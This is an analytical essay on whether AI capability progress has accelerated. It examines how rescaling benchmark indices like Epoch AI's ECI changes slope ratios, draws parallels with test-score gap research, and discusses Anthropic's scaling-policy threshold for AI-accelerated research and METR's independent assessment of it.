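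Epoch AI says the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. But OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, five months after the estimated break, and non-reasoning models sped up too. In Epoch AI's later table, the best non-reasoning models gained 1.4 points in the 13 months to April 2024 and 10 points in the next 10.5 months, up to GPT-4.5. Either the estimated date is a few months too early or something besides reasoning also helped. The later analysis also gives rates of 14 and 6 points a year, but these are for two kinds of model over partly the same period, so their ratio of 2.3 isn't a second measurement of the April break.

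### Making the acceleration disappear

A rescaling that keeps every model's rank can remove the acceleration. At the break, the best models had a capability of about 1.7 in Ho and colleagues' units. If the rescaling leaves scores up to 1.7 unchanged and multiplies every distance above 1.7 by 0.51, the later slope becomes 0.689 × 0.51, or 0.35 units a year, the same as the earlier one. GPT-4o moves from 1.77 to 1.74, o3 from 2.51 to 2.11 and GPT-5 from 2.65 to 2.18.

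When the scale changes, the predicted scores stay the same only if the response curves change too. On the old scale, one unit of capability added one logit on WinoGrande at every level. On the new scale, it adds one logit below 1.7 and 1.96 logits above. Every other benchmark's curve must also become 1.96 times as steep above 1.7.

This is evidence that the acceleration is real, because it would be an odd coincidence if the response curves of some forty benchmarks, written by different people about different subjects, all bent at the level the best models reached in April 2024. Anyone who assumes one simple shape for all response curves must also accept the acceleration.

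Few benchmarks could reveal such a bend, so the coincidence is less impressive than it sounds. A model at the break has an expected score of about 2% on ARC-AGI, so nearly all the useful ARC-AGI results come from stronger models and don't show how steep the curve is lower down. The fit estimates that part by assuming the curve is S-shaped.

Smooth rescalings can have this effect too. Lord's argument allows them, and two are easy to interpret. One is e^C, a model's predicted odds of a right answer on WinoGrande. The other is −e^(−C), the odds of a wrong answer with a minus sign so that higher is still better. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the value of a unit of C rises by a factor of about 2.7 on the first scale and falls by the same factor on the second, which is within the threefold range suggested earlier. The rates below use GLaM, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 3 Pro from Epoch AI's table.

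| Scale | Rate after April 2024 divided by rate before |
|---|---|
| Odds of a right answer | 5.6 |
| ECI points | 2.1 |
| Odds of a wrong answer, counted downwards | 0.85 |

So "progress has doubled its pace" fails the test. On the last scale, progress slowed slightly.

Newer benchmarks also have steeper slopes than older ones. Lord rescaled ability because harder questions had steeper curves, and the same rescaling would stretch the upper part of the ECI. If the benchmarks released since 2024 all measured capability above the break, matching the slopes of the older ones would take a stretch by a factor of about 1.5, and the acceleration would grow from 1.95 to 2.9. A better spacing than the ECI's would therefore not necessarily make the acceleration smaller.

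### Four measures that could share one bias

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity on a finite date. It fitted the curves to earlier results only, then judged them by how well they predicted later ones, mainly those of the following six months.

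For the first three measures, two separate lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. For WeirdML, a single straight line fit best.

The WeirdML result helps to show whether the acceleration came from the models or from the units. If it came entirely from the ECI's spacing, progress in logits would speed up by the same factor on every benchmark. The ECI's rates and WeirdML's slope imply that yearly growth in the odds of success on WeirdML should have risen from 1.9-fold to 3.3-fold in 2024. Epoch AI found no such change. It suggests that recent training has neglected WeirdML's setting, in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. The acceleration would then be real but limited to the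 kinds of work that developers trained for, mostly coding and mathematics. This evidence is limited, though, because WeirdML has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models.

Agreement among the other three measures may be weaker confirmation than it looks. From 2024 on, benchmark designers published many new tests, largely of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are skills that reasoning models are good at. The new tests also separate strong models more sharply than the old ones did. An index that includes them will give more weight to the new models' strengths, and part of that shift will look like faster progress.

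The same thing could have happened to the other two measures. In the mathematics index, only MATH Level 5 dates from before 2024, and its curve is less steep than those of the newer tests. METR's task suite joins very short software steps to much longer tasks. Small gains in reliability per step matter much more on the longer tasks, and the models' average score does rise faster from about the point where the short tasks run out. WeirdML is a single benchmark with no such join.

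Both explanations fit all four results. Refitting the scale using only benchmarks from before 2024 that still had room at the top, such as GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI, would help distinguish them. If the break remained, new benchmarks couldn't be its cause. Ho and colleagues refitted the scale a hundred times, dropping benchmarks at random, and the overall rate stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the refits. But random dropping leaves the proportion of old and new benchmarks about the same, so it can't detect a bias that the new ones share. The question also affects more recent claims because, according to Globaia, METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic takes its benchmark trend from the company's own version of the ECI.

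### Growing gaps in American schools

Education researchers have already seen a finding of this type change with the scale. In the United States, Black pupils enter kindergarten with lower average reading scores than white pupils, and on the published scales the gap widens over the next few years. Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, asked whether the gap still widens when the scores are rescaled in ways that preserve their order.

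A trend in the gap between two groups might not survive a change of scale. Suppose a test has four possible levels, two Black pupils are at levels 1 and 3, and two white pupils are at levels 2 and 3. A year later, everyone has moved up one level. If all the steps are equal, the gap is unchanged. If levels 1 and 2 are nearly the same and levels 3 and 4 are nearly the same, the gap grows from about 0 to about 1.15 standard deviations. If levels 2 and 3 are nearly the same, it shrinks from about 1.15 to about 0.

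Bond and Lang then searched for the rescalings of real test data that made the gap grow most and least. In a national survey of 11,414 children, the gap grew by 0.35 standard deviations on the published scale between kindergarten entry and the end of third grade. On other scales, the growth ranged from 0.05 to 0.64. In a second survey, one rescaling made the gap shrink from 0.24 to 0.06.

Some of these extreme scales are implausible because they treat large parts of the range as nearly equal. Bond and Lang therefore also looked for the scale on which scores at entry best predicted scores in third grade. On that scale the gap grew by 0.26, all of it after first grade. Their later paper, *The Black–White Education Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7* (2018), tied each score to how much schooling pupils eventually completed. After correcting for measurement error, it found no racial component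 in how the gap developed.

The claims of a widening gap and of AI acceleration both compare differences at one part of a scale with differences at another. Bond and Lang quote the psychologist Robert Thorndike, who warned in 1966 that unequal units usually do little harm in rough studies of relationships but matter much more for change scores.

American test specialists had a related dispute in the 1980s. H. D. Hoover, of the University of Iowa, objected to new scales based on item response theory, on which yearly gains and the spread between pupils shrank in the higher grades. Taken literally, the scales implied that weak pupils were catching up, which he found implausible. He preferred grade equivalents, which report each score as the grade whose typical pupil earns it. Wendy Yen, who worked for a test publisher that used the new scales, defended them.

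Differences between their scales could lead the two sides to disagree about whether growth slows. On a grade-equivalent scale, the typical pupil gains exactly one unit a year by definition, so average growth can't slow down. Similarly, an AI index expressed in months of frontier progress would always be a straight line, so it could never show an acceleration.

### Extrapolating to late 2028

Ho and colleagues extend their trend of 0.55 units a year for three years to forecast a capability of about 4.4 in late 2028, or about 192 ECI points. They then use their fitted line between capability and time horizons to convert this into a task length of 17 weeks of human work.

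The formula for that line, given earlier, leads to a different answer. (This recalculation is independent of the paper.)

| Capability in late 2028 | Hours | Weeks of 40 hours | Weeks of 168 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 (trend including older models) | 210 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 4.4 | 1,920 | 48 | 11 |
| 4.5 | 2,780 | 70 | 17 |

The formula yields 17 weeks only if capability is 4.5, a value that also appears in the paper's appendix, and people work day and night. In ordinary working weeks, the forecast is for tasks that take a skilled person 16 months. A reader who sees "17 weeks" will probably think of a four-month project of 680 hours, which is about a quarter as long. In their web summary, Ho and colleagues call the projection a "naive forecast" and give neither the figure in weeks nor a correction.

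A fourfold error in the length of a task shifts the forecast date by only about eight months. Conversely, a small uncertainty in the trend produces a large one in the horizon. The random refits give trends of 0.43 to 0.64 units a year, which imply horizons between 13 and 130 working weeks.

None of those ranges accounts for a change of scale. A forecaster in August 2025 could have drawn a straight line through GPT-4 and GPT-5 on each of the three scales above, then converted the results back to ECI points.

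| Scale on which the line is straight | Forecast for 9 June 2026 | Forecast for the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a right answer | 155 | 165 |
| ECI points | 158 | 184 |
| Odds of a wrong answer, counted downwards | 172 | none |
| Actual best score | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | |

All three scales rank GPT-4, GPT-5 and every other model in the same order, and their forecasts are only 17 points apart after ten months. After three years, one forecast is 165 and the last has no finite value, because its line reaches zero errors at the end of 2026. The first forecast predicts a score for the end of 2028 that the leading models had already passed in October 2026.

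The ECI's own spacing gave the closest forecast for June 2026, missing by 4 points while the other two missed by 8 and 9. One test with two starting points is weak evidence, but it shows that a scale can be useful for forecasting even if nobody can establish that its steps are equal amounts of capability. Past trends only need to have continued in a straight line on that scale, and we can check that with old data.

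### What a forecaster can do

Bond and Lang's search for the most predictive scale and Epoch AI's test on later results both judge scales by how well they predict. A forecaster can fit several scales to old data, see which best predicted the following months, and report the forecasts from all that did reasonably well. Choosing the scales before looking at the results prevents anyone from keeping only the convenient ones. Jacob (2016), in *Student test scores*, similarly advises education researchers to test whether results hold up when the scale changes, or to use ranks. Ranks are less useful for AI models, because a company can change them by releasing more models.

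The length of the forecast matters as well. Epoch AI checked its curves against results up to 12 months ahead, while the 2028 projection extends three years ahead from less than three years of data. When Ho and colleagues tested their forecast with a September 2024 cut-off, it underestimated the next year's progress because reasoning models arrived just afterwards.

It also helps to forecast something observable, such as the best score on a named benchmark on a given date under stated rules. The 2028 projection provides little of this kind to check. At 192 ECI points, the formula predicts 98% on WeirdML and more than 99.9% on ARC-AGI, and the rough slope worked out earlier gives about 99% on FrontierMath. Scores on these tests would be practically the same at any higher value, so checking the projection requires first writing harder benchmarks and placing them on the scale.

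Forecasts of dates avoid this problem, but only for models that trail the leaders. In April 2026, GLM-5.1 became the first Chinese model in Epoch AI's table to pass GPT-5's score. If the eight-month delay between those two models stays the same, a Chinese model should match Claude Fable 5's June 2026 score in February 2027. This forecast depends on the delay, which may well change, but not on the size of an ECI point.

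## Can a safety threshold rest on the slope of an index?

The claim that the pace of progress has doubled fails the rescaling test, yet a safety rule at Anthropic depends on it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for AI systems that greatly speed up AI research. On 10 November 2026, shortly before its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that eight days earlier, Anthropic had warned only that it might soon meet the threshold.

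The main public evidence that AI progress has sped up is a slope ratio, the rate of progress on an index after a chosen date divided by the rate before it.

### The wording of the threshold

Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, gives two ways to meet the threshold. Either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic recognises a dramatic acceleration if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities, if the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration, and if automating research or engineering plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling. Extra staff or compute doesn't count towards that part.

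The standard of proof is uneven. Anthropic has to observe or expect the doubling itself, but its cause only has to be plausible.

The new rate has to be double the rate Anthropic would have expected, and double the fastest extended rate it has observed without significant AI contributions to research. "Extended" means over at least three model generations, so the company can't pick a slow stretch as its baseline. An earlier version referred to AI compressing two years of "2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one. Anthropic (2026) explains in a note on the policy that readers could have read this as doubling researchers' productivity, and that the clearer wording of April 2026 refers to capabilities.

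The change of reference period also matters. On the public ECI, twice the rate from before April 2024 is 16 points a year, which the industry had nearly reached by 2025. Twice the rate since April 2024 is 30 points a year.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with effective compute. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute rises 9-fold. At twice the rate of progress, two years' growth happens in one year, and effective compute rises 81-fold. The rate of progress in this example is therefore the yearly increase in the logarithm of effective compute. At the average slope from the LLaMA models, the 9-fold rise would add about 9 ECI points and the 81-fold rise about 18.

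That partly answers the objection that the ECI's spacing is arbitrary. If ECI scores rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, the ratio of two slopes on the index is the ratio that Anthropic's example calls for. But this works only if the conversion between ECI points and effective compute stays the same over time. If newer training recipes gained as much from each tenfold increase in compute as LLaMA 2 did, and older ones gained only the LLaMA average, a doubling of the ECI's slope would mean that effective compute was growing only 1.7 times as fast.

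### What happens when Anthropic crosses it

Unlike OpenAI's generational threshold, Anthropic's doesn't require a halt. The policy pairs it with a list of plans, including ambitious security research, monitoring of all critical development work, systematic alignment tests and risk reports that an outside expert reviews. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. The outside review is compulsory when a risk report covers models above the threshold and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk.

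Anthropic commits to delaying development if it has or will soon have such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are level on the ECI, so clear evidence that no competitor is close would be hard to find.

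A false alarm therefore does Anthropic little harm, so it is reasonable to act on expectations and plausible causes. If the same ratio triggered a halt, the company would have a strong reason to dispute every choice behind the ratio.

### The slope ratio in the Mythos Preview card

In April 2026, Anthropic used the slope ratio in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests. The index was Anthropic's "internal fork of ECI", not Epoch AI's public version, and Anthropic corrected the card a day after publication to make this distinction (Anthropic, 2026).

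According to hugobowne's overview of the card, the curve bent upwards, and progress after the bend was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic placed the bend. Anthropic attributed it to advances by human researchers and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

A range that wide can come from a single good model. Suppose a company gains one point a month, except for one release that adds 8 extra points. The simplest slope ratio is the average monthly gain since the break divided by the old rate. The table shows this ratio for breaks at different distances from the latest model, provided the 8-point jump comes after the break.

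| Months since the break | Ratio after one step of 8 points | Ratio if the pace has doubled for good |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 24 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

A single step worth eight months of ordinary progress gives a ratio of 4.3 if the break was 2.4 months ago and 1.86 if it was 9.3 months ago, so one step could produce Anthropic's whole range. Distinguishing a step from a lasting change requires results from later models, because the ratio shrinks each month after a step.

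The blogger thezvi, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, gives values from two later cards. The next table adds them to the others.

| Source | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Card for Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 1.86 to 4.3 |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | 1.97 |
| Card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | at least 1.5 |
| Card for a Haiku model | about 1.7 |
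| METR, with unreleased models, November 2026 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |

The values from the cards fell after April, as they would after a single step, but "at least 1.5" is also compatible with a ratio of 2. METR's figures come from its work inside the company.

### METR inside Anthropic

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In the public version of the risk report, Anthropic had stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought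 was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2.

The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the public version of a report of about 100 pages. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Its staff saw benchmark scores of unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute figures, internal surveys and forecasts for a future model. They also interviewed about 15 employees. In return, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted material.

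Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, but he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal, according to the German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

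Based on all the evidence, including what Anthropic redacted, most METR staff on the project judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. The interval for the slope of Anthropic's in-house index, which METR calls AECI, is narrower, from 1.5 to 2.8, because it covers only the statistical error of that one measurement.

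The threshold of 2 lies well inside both ranges. If the error in the measured ratio of 1.9 is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. The index alone therefore could not show with confidence whether Anthropic had doubled its pace.

METR says its estimate may be too low, because some growth rates rose again recently and the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. It may instead be too high, because the index favours tasks with checkable answers and Anthropic's unusually slow progress from 2023 to 2025 lowers the baseline. A slow baseline would also matter under the policy's wording, which specifies the fastest extended rate.

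### One step or a new trend?

On public models alone, thezvi accepts that one can argue for a single jump at Mythos Preview with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged, although he was always sceptical of this reading. He thinks the unreleased models rule it out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October 2026. If there had been only a single jump, they should lie on a line parallel to the old trend, and by thezvi's account they don't.

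Mythos Preview came out in the middle of METR's twelve-month window, where a single jump in scores has the most influence on the slope of a fitted line. If the models were evenly spread over the window, a jump worth only about seven months of ordinary progress would be enough to produce a ratio of 1.9. The scores of the three newest models therefore matter more than the ratio.

Adding unreleased models can also inflate a ratio if models in the two periods are dated differently. If the older models were dated by release and the newest by the end of training, two months before release, 14 months of progress would appear to fit into 12, turning a ratio of 1.6 into 1.9. METR's data include one unreleased model from 2022, but a single early model wouldn't correct for this.

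### What a stretched scale does to the ratio

A slope ratio, like any ratio of gaps, doesn't depend on the index's zero or unit, but it does depend on other choices. Nobody outside Anthropic can recalculate the ratio on the company's in-house index, but the public ECI gives a rough idea of how much those choices matter.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) scored 142.5 in the early edition, and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scores 162.5 in the September 2026 edition. Anthropic's best score thus rose by 9.8 points a year in the first interval and 28.7 in the second, or 2.9 times as fast. But these scores come from different editions, and OpenAI's o3 gained 2.8 points between them. If Sonnet 4.5 gained the same amount, the ratio falls to about 2.1.

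| Assumption | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 at its old score, 142.5 | 2.9 |
| Sonnet 4.5 moved up by 2.8 points | 2.1 |
| Moved up, and a point near Fable 5 counts three times as much as one near Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 |
| Moved up, and a point near Fable 5 counts a third as much | 1.2 |

The correction to Sonnet 4.5 has such a large effect because the model ends one interval and begins the next, as GPT-4 does between GPT-3 and GPT-5. METR's fit uses many more models, so each one matters less, but a threefold stretch would shift the fit's result in much the same way.

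Someone who accepts Anthropic's effective-compute example would consider a threefold stretch unreasonable, since the example fixes the spacing. That is a sensible position for applying the policy, but it doesn't support the claim that models are becoming more capable, or more dangerous, twice as fast, because how capability or danger grows with effective compute is a separate question.

### What caused the change?

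A slope ratio can't show why progress sped up. In April, Anthropic credited its human researchers. By November, METR thought AI was probably causing most of the acceleration at that point, although other causes had played a large role in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are redacted.

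"Most of the acceleration" could still mean a modest effect. With a ratio of 1.9, the increase is 0.9 of the old rate. If AI accounts for just over half of that increase, Anthropic would have reached about 1.45 times the old rate without it, so AI made progress only about 1.3 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. If AI accounts for all of the increase, the factor is 1.9. The policy's plausibility test covers both cases, even though only a strong effect of AI on its own development is likely to compound.

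Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted text. From the public report and the policy, she concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, and she argues that a doubling implies a far larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Her reason is that training compute is growing no faster than before. In Anthropic's example, a year at double the rate would therefore combine 3-fold growth in compute with 27-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). Cotra uses a range of two to three times the normal pace.

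Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments contribute equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Because fast progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra estimates that the speed-up needed by now is about 10, with a lot of uncertainty.

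Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the figure that staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. This is close to Cotra's 10, but the agreement depends on the assumption that labour contributes half of research output. If it contributed a third, her range of 4 to 9 would become 8 to 27, and if it contributed two-thirds, 3 to 5.

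### Evidence other than benchmarks

Researchers' productivity can be evidence of the pace of progress, but Anthropic's policy rules it out as a definition because twice the labour doesn't produce twice the progress. If labour and experiments have equal weight, and so do algorithms and compute, a 12-fold productivity gain would make algorithmic progress about 3.5 times as fast and overall progress about 2.2 times as fast. A 6-fold gain would make overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. These figures are probably too high because they ignore the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

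Whether Anthropic is above or below the threshold therefore depends on whether its staff were 6 or 12 times as productive, and surveys are too imprecise to settle that. The 12-fold figure comes from interviews and informal polls on the company's chat system. In May, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

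Counting research results avoids relying on self-reports. METR researchers Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush have looked for an acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. These counts have a natural unit, the discovery, but one discovery can matter far more than another, and a change in the speed of research inside one company may take years to appear in the counts.

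Measured gains in algorithmic efficiency come closest to what Anthropic's policy describes, and the company tracks them for both pretraining and reinforcement learning. They would express progress directly in multiples of compute, without benchmarks, although pretraining efficiency alone misses the same progress that perplexity misses. METR saw the company's records of these gains, but the public did not.

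Zinner points out that a company can meet the threshold even if one of its models falls short. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day's filing concerned expected progress. A threshold that a company can meet through expected progress is very hard for outsiders to check, because the forecast depends on unreleased models, an in-house index and a choice of scale.

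Anthropic could reduce this difficulty by publishing the baseline as a fixed number, along with the benchmarks, the break and the rule for dating models, before the next results come in. The policy requires the old rate to last at least three model generations but sets no minimum for the new rate, so a single step worth a year of progress could count as a doubling. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of its pace and where it stands against the policy.
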